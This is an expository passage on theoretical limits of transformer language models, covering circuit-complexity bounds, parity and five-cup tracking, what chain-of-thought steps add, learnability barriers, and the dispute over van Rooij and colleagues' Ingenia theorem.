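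Complexity theorists use circuits to describe exactly what a shallow computation can do. A circuit is a network of simple gates with no loops. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, before it leaves the circuit. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least some set number of its inputs are 1. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits can solve it with a depth that stays the same as the input length n grows, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Definitions usually also require that a simple program can generate the circuit for each input length, because otherwise the class would include problems that no computer can solve.

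Sorting a list and multiplying two numbers are both in TC0, so the class is not trivial. A TC0 circuit can perform a huge number of operations, as long as they don't have to happen in a long sequence.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that everything a transformer computes in one pass lies within TC0, provided that the length of its internal numbers is at most proportional to log n, where n is the number of words in the input. (The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.) Threshold circuits of fixed depth can add, multiply and compare numbers this short, so they can also compute each layer and any fixed stack of layers. In *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), David Chiang extended the result to numbers far longer than any practical model uses.

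This upper limit follows from the description of the transformer without any unproved conjecture, but most claims about what lies beyond it depend on one. Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a transformer can't solve perfectly in one pass, including systems of linear equations and satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For linear equations, they assume that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that some program can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of n. For satisfiability, they assume that TC0 is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check that quickly. Most researchers believe both assumptions, but neither has been proved.

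Merrill and Sabharwal also note that their results concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer might solve short cases easily. The results don't cover a model that reads its own output back in, as every LLM with a chain of thought does.

### Parity again

Parity is in TC0, because Rumelhart's network computes it and is a threshold circuit of fixed depth. The TC0 limit therefore gives no reason to think a transformer can't compute parity. Work on parity since 2019 shows how much results about what transformers can compute depend on how theorists model the transformer.

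*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) examines two versions of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words. With hard attention, each attention unit reads only the highest-scoring position. With soft attention, which real models use, each unit takes a weighted average over all positions.

Hahn proved unconditionally that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity for every input length. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits at values that receive the highest attention scores. The output then depends on only a handful of the other bits, however long the input is. Flipping one of the remaining bits changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer gets one of the two strings wrong.

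For soft attention, Hahn proved only that changing one bit among n changes the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. On very long strings, the probabilities that the transformer gives to "odd" and "even" therefore both drift towards 50%. But a transformer that gives the right answer a probability of 50.01% every time still has perfect accuracy. Hahn explained that he couldn't rule this out in general, because a proof that soft-attention transformers can't evaluate logical formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

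Chiang and Cholak then built a two-layer soft-attention transformer that computes parity exactly. The first layer averages the bits to get the proportion of ones, then uses this to mark the position whose number equals the count of ones (position seven if there are seven ones). The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. The network was right on every string they tried, at lengths of up to 1,000. Its confidence fell towards 50% on longer strings, as Hahn had predicted, but they showed that a standard rescaling step inside the transformer can restore it.

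Their construction gave the transformer each position as a fraction of the total length, which language models don't usually use. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) gives a construction without this and several other artificial features, but it uses four layers instead of two.

They also proved, unconditionally, that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for strings of every length. The proof relies on the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all strings. For parity this average is n, the length of the string, because every change alters the answer. For any function a one-layer transformer computes, the average grows only about as fast as the square root of n. Some two-layer transformers can compute parity, but in practice training has great difficulty finding the right parameters on long strings, which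 is a limit on learning rather than on the design.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone swaps two at a time. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E. Then swapping positions 2 and 4 gives B D C A E, and swapping 1 and 5 gives E D C A B. The task is to read a list of n swaps and give the final order.

Counting the 1s is enough to compute parity, even though it can also look like a task that requires going through the input in sequence, because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Tracking the cups takes more than counting how often each swap occurs. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, they would have left the row as D A C B E instead of B D C A E. With four cups or fewer, mathematicians can break the problem down into several rounds of counting, which a TC0 circuit can do, but this method fails with five cups.

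A circuit can still save time by merging the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then merging the results in pairs until one remains. For 1,024 swaps this takes ten rounds, and each doubling of the list adds one more. The depth therefore grows with the logarithm of n, which puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using gates with at most two inputs. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. If TC0 circuits could do it for every n, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

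So if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer can track five cups in one pass for every n. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) calls it a widely believed conjecture that the two classes differ, and derives from it that a transformer also cannot follow a chain of links through a graph in one pass, or in any fixed number of written steps. But a transformer with a single layer can do it by writing out one link after another.

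The same trick works for the cups. If the model writes down the new order after every swap, each step requires only the last order it wrote and the next swap on the list. The model therefore finishes a list of any length n in n steps. This part of the argument doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

The impossibility result has limited practical importance because it concerns a fixed transformer that must handle lists of *every* length. If each round of merging took four layers, for example, a 100-layer transformer with ideal parameters could do 25 rounds, enough for more than 33 million swaps. It would fail on longer lists, but few people will ever need to process lists that long.

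He and colleagues tested trained transformers on a close relative of the task, in which each move rearranges five objects through an even number of swaps. There are 60 possible arrangements, so a guess is right 1.67% of the time. Small four-layer transformers that had learned to write down every intermediate arrangement made no errors on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written arrangements with filler, random symbols or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

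They also trained transformers to track the objects without writing anything, giving them the correct arrangement at every position during training. A two-layer model kept track for about 8 moves, a four-layer model for about 30, and an eight-layer model for about 110. The range nearly quadrupled each time the depth doubled, which agrees with the theory that depth is the limiting factor.

Some of their other results have less to do with the theorem. A four-layer model that wrote only every second arrangement, or fewer, did no better than chance. But a transformer of that depth can follow about 30 moves in one pass, so it is easily expressive enough to handle two at a time, and the failure must have come from training. They also gave the task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight LLM from 2025. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time on four moves and 29% on eight, and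 without a chain it was right no more than 3% of the time. The theorem is about ever-longer lists, so it can't explain a failure on four moves. The Qwen models also did equally badly without a chain on two similar tasks that *are* in TC0.

### What written steps add

The cups example is one instance of a more general result. Each time a model writes a step and reads it back, it gets another pass through all its layers. Several groups have worked out how much more a model can compute this way, depending on how many steps it may write.

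A fixed number of steps, say twenty for every input, does not let a transformer compute anything outside TC0, because twenty shallow circuits in a row still have a fixed depth. Letting the number of steps grow with log n does not either, according to a 2024 theorem that *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises. A model chooses each written symbol from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible chains this short is at most some fixed power of n. A shallow circuit could examine all of them at once and pick out the one that the model would have written.

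A transformer can track the five cups in a number of steps proportional to n by writing down the new state after each change. The same method works for any other system with a fixed number of states.

Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that writing out steps also lets transformers do dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve large problems by building a table of answers to smaller ones. To find the fewest coins that make 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4, a program finds the fewest for 5, 3 and 2, takes the smallest of those numbers and adds one. A model can write the table one entry at a time. Feng's group also argued that transformers of fixed depth can't solve some of these problems without writing out steps, an argument that again depends on an unproved assumption about circuits.

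If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal published this result in 2024, and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a closely related one the same year. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for hard attention.

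The proof that transformers can solve everything in P uses a Turing machine, the simple model computer that Turing described in 1936. The machine has a tape of symbols and a head that, at each step, reads one symbol, overwrites it and moves one place left or right. The transformer simulates the machine by writing one entry per step, which records the symbol written, the machine's new internal state and the direction the head moved. To write the next entry, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head. It computes the head's position from the recorded moves, then uses attention to find the last entry that wrote a symbol at that position.

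The other direction is easier to prove. An ordinary computer can carry out each pass of a transformer in time bounded by a power of n. If the chain's length is also bounded by a power of n, then so is the time for the whole calculation, and the transformer can't solve any problem outside P.

With no limit on the number of steps, the same method makes a transformer Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program. An early proof by Jorge Pérez and colleagues in 2019 assumed numbers of unlimited precision. Real models have limited precision and a limited context window (the amount of text they can take in at once), so strictly speaking they aren't Turing-complete, but neither is a laptop, because its memory is finite.

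| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can compute | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number | Only problems in TC0 | None |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 | None |
| Proportional to n | Five cups, and any other system with a fixed number of states | None, but the claim that one pass can't do this needs TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | None, but the claim that this is more than one pass can do needs TC0 ≠ P |
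| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute | None |

These theorems remove one argument for a hard limit, which is that transformers can't reason through long problems because they have a fixed number of layers. That argument applies to models that have to answer at once, but almost every leading model now writes out steps first. The steps seem to matter on ordinary mathematics as well as on cups. When He and colleagues removed the chain of thought from Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the share of correct answers fell by 82 percentage points. When they kept the first half of each chain, the model was right on 33% of the problems, and the kept half already stated the answer on 38%. The model seems to have reached most of its answers while writing out the steps, rather than before it started.

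The TC0 limit applies again to models that reason without writing out their steps, unless the number of internal steps grows with the input. Some of these experimental models feed a list of numbers back into the network instead of a word, and others draft a whole answer and revise it repeatedly.

But these theorems, like the universal approximation theorem, show only that suitable parameters exist. Haotian Ye, one of Feng's co-authors, warned in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* that how a model is trained determines whether it gets close to what is theoretically possible. Qwen3-32B could write as many steps as the cup-like task needed but still failed on most lists of eight moves.

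### How many steps a problem needs

Written steps take time and money, so it matters how few a model needs. The theorem about logarithmic chains implies that any problem outside TC0 needs a chain that grows faster than log n. This bound still leaves a wide range of possible lengths, since log n is only about 20 when n is a million.

Amiri and colleagues proved much stronger lower bounds, which are unconditional but apply only to hard attention. The number of steps in the chain has to grow at least in proportion to n for the parity of n bits, the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers, and the median of n numbers. Finding out whether a path connects two points in a network takes a number of steps at least proportional to the number of connections times the logarithm of the number of points.

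The proof extends Hahn's. It again fixes some of the input bits so that they capture the attention units, after which each written symbol can depend on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is short compared with the input, fixing those few bits as well determines every symbol in the chain, including the final answer. Many input bits are still free, and flipping one of them changes the parity but not the model's answer.

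They also found a chain close to the minimum length for each problem. For multiplication, the school method takes about n² steps, but a method based on the Fourier transform takes only about n log n. Small transformers trained on the Fourier method succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 binary digits, while those trained without written steps failed to generalise. For parity, on strings of up to 500 bits, the models still worked when the chain left out one or two of every three steps, but did worse when it left out more.

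It isn't clear how far these bounds apply to real LLMs. Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention transformer computes parity with no written steps, so the parity bound is false for soft attention. Amiri and colleagues accept that their results depend on the hard-attention model, and leave open whether soft attention permits much shorter chains that training can still find. They also found that the chains two LLMs, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote for parity and multiplication grew at least in proportion to input length, but this doesn't prove that the models needed chains that long.

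Even if the bounds held for all transformers, reasoning would still be possible, but longer problems would take more steps. People also need more steps to multiply longer numbers. A model with a harness doesn't have to write out every step, because it can write a short program for the cups or the multiplication and have an ordinary computer run it.

Binghui Peng and colleagues studied a different task, function composition, which means using the answer to one question to answer another. Quanta Magazine's example is to work out when Frédéric Chopin's father was born, from the facts that his father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771. Peng's group proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that a transformer with one layer can't do this reliably if it has too few parameters, and that the number it needs grows with the set of possible questions. A smaller model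 can't carry enough information from one fact to the other in a single layer.

An earlier argument about transformers with many layers relied on a well-known conjecture in complexity theory. In December 2024, Peng and two colleagues published a proof that doesn't need it. The proof shows that a transformer with any fixed number of layers will fail at some tasks that compose many functions in a row, unless the model grows with the problem. Peng told Quanta Magazine that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but scaling up the problems makes them too hard again.

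Quanta Magazine concluded that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". That is right for a model of a given size that has to answer immediately, but misleading for models that write out steps, since a model can look up a person's father, write down his name and then look up his birthday. According to Amiri and colleagues, the multilayer proof also includes a result on how much written steps help with repeated composition. The article also calls chain of thought merely a more sophisticated form of pattern matching, but if pattern matching includes carrying out every polynomial-time algorithm, it is hard to see what practical reasoning the term leaves out.

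### What depends on unproved conjectures

The conditional results depend on unproven conjectures. If someone found a threshold circuit of fixed depth that tracked five cups, TC0 and NC1 would be equal, and the argument that one pass can't track the cups would fail. The results of Hahn, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, and Amiri and colleagues would still hold, as would Peng's proof for many layers, because none of them assumes a conjecture.

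## What can be learned in feasible time

A small network may be able to compute a function perfectly and still have almost no chance of learning it. To learn the function, a training method must find suitable parameters with a feasible amount of data and computation.

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error, and calculates, for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats with a new batch. This is like walking downhill in fog by feeling the slope of the ground. It works as long as the ground slopes, but if the ground is almost flat except for one narrow hole, the walker will probably never find the hole.

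### A secret subset of 30 bits

Parity problems can produce a loss surface this flat. Suppose someone secretly picks some positions out of 30, say the 3rd, 11th and 20th, and labels random 30-bit strings "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in those positions. The learner sees the strings and their labels and has to work out the rule. Each position is either in the secret subset or not, so there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, about 1.07 billion. For any one of them, a small network with the right parameters can compute the label.

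A learner that has found the 3rd and 11th positions but missed the 20th still does no better than guessing, since it labels exactly half of all strings correctly. The same is true of any wrong subset, because its labels differ from the true ones whenever the positions that belong to only one of the two subsets contain an odd number of ones, which happens for half of all strings.

The weakness of the training signal can be worked out. Write "even" as +1 and "odd" as −1, and let χ_T(x) be the label of string x if the secret subset is T. If training minimises the squared error, T affects the slope for a given parameter only through one quantity:

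the average, over all strings x, of g(x) · χ_T(x)

Here g(x) is how much the network's output on x changes when the parameter changes, and we assume it stays between −1 and 1. By a standard theorem of Fourier analysis, the squares of these averages sum to at most 1 over all 2³⁰ possible subsets. The average for a typical subset is therefore at most about 1/2¹⁵, or 0.00003, so the slopes are almost the same whichever subset is the secret one. The random error in an average over m examples is about 1/√m, so detecting such a small difference would take about a billion examples.

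Michael Kearns built a general theory around this problem in the 1990s. In his model, a learner can't see individual examples and can only make statistical queries, each of which returns the average of some quantity to within a tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one query can test at most about 1/τ² subsets. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 subsets per query, so a billion subsets take about 100,000 queries, which a computer could manage. With 100 bits, it would take more than 10²⁶ queries.

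The problem is much easier if the subset is small. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 positions out of 30, but about 155 million ways to choose 15. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a learner that relies on statistical queries can't do much better than trying every subset of the right size. Ordinary networks came close to that limit in its experiments, often doing no better than chance for a long time before improving suddenly.

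### The same problem as algebra

A learner that looks at individual examples can find the subset quickly if all the labels are correct. Each position has an unknown, s, which is 1 if the position is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation that fixes whether a sum of these unknowns is odd or even. For instance, if there are three positions and the strings 110, 011 and 100 are all labelled odd, then s₁ + s₂ is odd, s₂ + s₃ is odd, and s₁ is odd. So s₁ is 1, which makes s₂ equal to 0 and s₃ equal to 1, and the subset consists of positions 1 and 3.

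Gaussian elimination, the usual method of solving equations by combining them, does this for any number of positions. For 30 positions, it needs about 32 random examples on average and tens of thousands of elementary steps. The billion possible subsets are therefore an obstacle to learning from averages, but not to learning in general. An LLM can also avoid this obstacle if the examples are in its prompt and its harness lets it run a short elimination program.

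It is harder to say exactly which kinds of training the limit covers. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon explain in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that a gradient is an average over examples, so training that measures gradients only approximately is a form of statistical-query learning. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out two gaps in the usual argument. Kearns's theory allows worst-case errors in the averages, whereas the errors in real training are random. The theory also proves that each algorithm fails on *some* parity, which leaves open whether any particular parity is hard. The 2025 paper closes part of the second gap by proving that slightly perturbed gradient descent fails on every fixed parity above a certain size, for networks with a single middle layer.

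One network can learn any parity by gradient descent on small batches. Its designers chose its structure and starting parameters so that training performs Gaussian elimination. The design is artificial, but it shows that the limit depends on the network and its starting parameters as well as on the training method.

Wrong labels make the problem harder for every learner. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, fewer than one in 10⁴⁵ batches of 1,000 examples will have no errors, and elimination on a batch with errors gives a meaningless answer. Nobody knows an efficient method for large noisy parities, and cryptographers have designed codes that are secure only if there isn't one. This may be a limit on every learner, but nobody has proved that an efficient method is impossible.

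Learning can also be hard when the examples contain no noise. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) first derives a limit from noise-free parities, but calls it "somewhat unconvincing" because an algorithm the limit doesn't cover can learn them. A second proof in the paper is based on learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard for all algorithms. If they are right, no efficient program could learn the behaviour of some fairly small networks from examples.

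### The globality barrier

Ordinary reasoning involves following chains of links far more often than finding secret subsets. For example, if task 4 has priority over task 1, and task 1 over task 5, then task 4 has priority over task 5. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied whether transformers that start from random parameters can learn to combine such links.

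The researchers first tried random networks of 24 points and 24 links. After about 2,000 training steps, a transformer could correctly say more than 80% of the time whether two points were connected. Further tests suggested that it was using shortcuts, such as how many links each point had, rather than following paths. So they designed the cycle task, which has no shortcuts. The transformer gets a jumbled list of links between 2n points and has to say whether two given points are connected. The links form either one ring, with the two given points on opposite sides, or two separate rings of n points, with one of the given points in each.

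The training needed grew roughly exponentially with n. Abbe and colleagues used models in the style of GPT-2, a 2019 LLM, with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters. A person could solve any of the cases they tested by tracing the links with a pencil, but the smallest model failed to learn the task for rings of seven or more points after about 51 million examples (100,000 training steps of 512 new examples each).

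Abbe and colleagues explain the failure by the task's globality degree, the smallest number of input symbols that, together with a count of how often each symbol occurs, give a usable amount of information about the answer. Information is "usable" if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For the parity of k secret bits out of n, where k is at most half of n, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 of the bits give no information about the parity. For the cycle task it is at least n, because any n − 1 links look the same whether there is one ring or two. With rings of seven points, combining six links still gives a model no information about the answer, so gradient descent has no partial success to build on.

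Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do even slightly better than chance on a task if, and only if, the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved only that training fails on one variant of the cycle task, where the input contains either three small rings or one big one, under technical assumptions about the starting parameters and the precision of training. The conjecture doesn't apply to a model that has already learned something relevant from other data, and they leave pre-trained models to later work.

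They also tried giving the transformer a scratchpad, their term for space in which to write a chain of thought. The results depended on how they trained it:

- **No guidance on what to write.** They conjecture that the barrier remains, and proved this for the same variant of the cycle task. The extra space gives the model more memory and computation, but training still has no signal that favours useful notes.
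- **Worked steps to imitate.** The transformer learned the cycle task easily when the training examples listed the points along the path. Each step then requires only finding the next link, and the globality degree falls to 3.
- **Worked steps, with each new step based only on the question and the previous step.** This version, which they call an inductive scratchpad, also helped the model on problems longer than those in training.

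In a test with 24 points, the model trained on paths of 6 steps and then had to follow paths of 12. With ordinary worked steps, it soon reached perfect accuracy on the short paths but failed on the long ones. With the inductive scratchpad, it could follow the long paths too. The inductive scratchpad hides older steps, which seems to have stopped the model from learning habits tied to the length of the path.

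Inductive scratchpads also let models trained on parities of up to 30 bits handle 50 to 55 bits. For addition, one version went from 10-digit numbers in training to 18 digits, and another went from 4 digits to 26 but needed a less natural way of writing the numbers. Earlier methods had gone from 10 digits to 12, from 5 to 15 and from 40 to 65, though the settings are only roughly comparable. These are real gains, but people designed the steps, and even the best models stopped working at some length, while the rule for addition works at any length.

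### Who supplies the steps

Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that a task that is unlearnable from questions and answers alone can become learnable when the training data include intermediate results. Their proof applies to tasks that break down into a feasible number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results.

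The secret parity meets this condition. If the subset is the 3rd, 11th and 20th bits, the worked steps would give the 3rd bit, then the parity of the 3rd and 11th, then the parity of all three. Each new symbol depends on only two earlier symbols, so a learner that tests pairs has a few hundred to consider at each step, instead of a billion subsets.

Eran Malach extended this idea in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023). He proved that even a very simple predictor that adds up weighted inputs can learn any function a computer can calculate efficiently, if the training data show the steps of the calculation in enough detail. He proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the number of intermediate symbols it requires. On this view, much of an LLM's reasoning ability comes from training on text that contains intermediate steps rather than from the transformer's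 design.

Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a transformer trained by gradient descent of limited precision needs a very large number of updates to learn a secret parity if the training data contains no intermediate steps. A single update is enough if the training also rewards correct intermediate parities and shows the model the correct earlier steps while it learns each new one. The model can also learn efficiently from steps it generates itself, provided the training includes a way to check that they are consistent.

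These theorems remove much of the barrier, but whoever wrote the worked steps for the secret parity already knew the secret. Similarly, a textbook's author could solve the problems before the student learned to. If learning systems always needed somebody else's steps, they could become fast and reliable at known kinds of reasoning and still be unable to find a new kind.

Models might instead find steps by trial and error, with a reward for a correct final answer. This seems hopeless at first for the secret parity, because there are only two possible answers. A chain of random steps earns the reward half the time, and lucky chains get the same reward as sound ones. When answers are harder to guess, rewards are more informative but much rarer. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of choosing each one correctly, it will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

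*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, the 2026 paper on following links through a graph, proves that a one-layer transformer can discover the step-by-step method by trial and error, using rewards for final answers alone. The training problems must include enough that need only a few steps. The model solves those by luck, learns to follow a link, and can then extend the method to longer chains. If nearly all the problems are long, learning becomes infeasible.

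Nikolaos Tsilivis, Eran Malach and colleagues found another condition in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). They studied parity with training data in which most examples give only the answer and a few also show the steps. A model that only imitates this data usually skips the steps and guesses. Rewarding correct answers makes the rare worked solutions more common, because they are correct more often, and the model soon writes out its steps routinely. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that this training is efficient as long as the share of worked examples isn't exponentially small.

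In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), Nirmit Joshi and colleagues distinguished how much data a learner needs from how much computing it needs. When the learner sees only questions and answers, without the intermediate steps, a modest number of examples may contain enough information to identify the right rule, but finding that rule can take an infeasible amount of computing. Showing the learner the steps can make the rule easy to find.

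So a system doesn't need a teacher for every step, but it needs somewhere to start, such as easy problems or a few worked solutions. Human writing gives LLMs many of both. These proofs don't show how far a system can get from that start, because they all concern small models and artificial tasks for which the theorist already knows a good method.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no feasible procedure can produce human-like AI by learning from data. Their theorem covers all possible learning methods, so if their conclusion followed, it would be a hard limit on every learning system.

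They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D, and each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors. She may use any learning method and may assume that a suitable program exists. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies

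Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes at most n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and A has to do slightly better than that. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia's chance of success can be similarly small.

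The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A player gets samples of strings x, each with a label y that is 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin. The player has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The argument then runs as follows:

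1. Suppose some method M solves AI-by-Learning in a time bounded by a fixed power of n.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give M its samples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on new samples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
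5. M therefore provides a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem. Assuming that there is no such way, M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They extend the conclusion to single abilities, including reasoning and problem-solving, because they think these also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because combining the pieces would then have to be intractable.

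Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the source of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any source that a fast program could sample from. A method might learn from human behaviour and still fail on the strange sources that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method learns from *every* such source, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

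He illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same if D is a source of these photographs, so the proof would show that learning to classify them is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. It would also show that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

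The original paper contains two possible defences. The first is that D isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to sample from it. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows sources of gibberish that no person would produce. The second is that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than the real one, so the real one must be at least as hard. But her method must cope with every source, which makes her task harder in one important way, and nobody has shown that the easier conditions make up for this.

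Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can learn the algorithms from their inputs and outputs. Perhaps human behaviour contains unlearnable parts like these. But people do long calculations with pen and paper, and a record of the intermediate steps might make those calculations learnable, as it does with parity. Someone would also have to show that the unlearnable part matters, since being unable to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, which nobody can do, is not a defect in a reasoner.

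His objection seems decisive against the theorem as a proof about human-like AI, though he acknowledges that it doesn't show human behaviour *is* learnable. His paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless repeat their conclusion in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, without a new proof that human behaviour has the structure the theorem needs.

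Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth has already produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event happened or the usual assumptions about intractability are false. This fairly challenges the view that no process could feasibly produce a system with human-level language. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because evolution didn't rely on samples of human behaviour, took billions of years and involved vast numbers of organisms.

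If P and NP differ, as is usually assumed, no method can solve an NP-hard problem in time bounded by a fixed power of n. This doesn't imply that the time must grow exponentially. Theorists usually relied on the exponential time hypothesis for that stronger claim, but AI systems have now disproved it, so calling the time "astronomical" needs more support.

The theorem is also about imitating people, which differs from reasoning well. Dr Ingenia's program fails if it does something no person would do, even if its answer is correct. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis only had to be valid, even if no human mathematician would have written it that way.

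### No free lunch

Guerzhoy's dispute with van Rooij and colleagues is partly about an older result, the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner has seen seven of the answers. Two rules fit those seven, one with "yes" for the last input and one with "no". If every rule is equally likely, no learner can do better than chance on that input. More generally, all learning algorithms have the same average error on unseen inputs when every possible rule is weighted equally.

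*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that learning can be general only relative to a particular range of tasks, because a learner that does well on some tasks has to do badly on others. That is correct, but it applies to people too. Almost all possible tasks are random tables of answers that nobody would want to learn, whereas the real world has patterns that make reasoning useful.

Success depends on whether a learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, suits the tasks it will face. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which learn easily from photographs because their design includes the assumption Brooks mentioned, that an object is the same wherever it appears. That assumption would not help with random dots. The human brain is some evidence that a suitable bias for human-level reasoning exists, but nobody has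 proved that one exists in a form engineers can find.

A learner can also do well without learning everything. In *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes how an LLM assigns probabilities to possible next words instead of picking one. When part of its data comes from a process too complex to predict, such as a cryptographic generator of random-looking bits, the best it can do is give every outcome about the same probability. It can still predict the rest of the data well.

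Some apparent failures of learning are due to missing information. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) relate the limit they describe in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* to the no-free-lunch theorem. They imagine a patient who reports pain on a scale of 1 to 10. Different conditions can produce the same number, so an LLM that sees only the number will sometimes recommend the wrong treatment, however much data it has trained on. A human doctor with only the number would make the same mistakes, and either could do better by asking another question.

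## Whether learned rules carry over to new combinations

People are strongly inclined to learn rules that apply to everything of a kind. A child who understands "walk twice" and then learns a made-up verb, "dax", will understand "dax twice" straight away. Researchers call this systematic generalisation, which means applying a learned rule correctly to new combinations of familiar parts. Since the 1980s, sceptics have argued that neural networks either lack this ability or get it only by imitating the symbolic programs they were supposed to replace.

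### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The classic argument dates from 1988. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn were attacking connectionism, the theory that the mind works as a neural network. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that nobody learns a first language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of thinking:

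1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement, as the two sentences do.
3. A network that only links its units by association has no such parts and arrangements, so it gives no reason why one ability should come with the other.
4. Someone could wire a network to store and rearrange the parts. But that network would be implementing a symbol system, much as transistors implement a word processor, and the symbol system would do the explaining.

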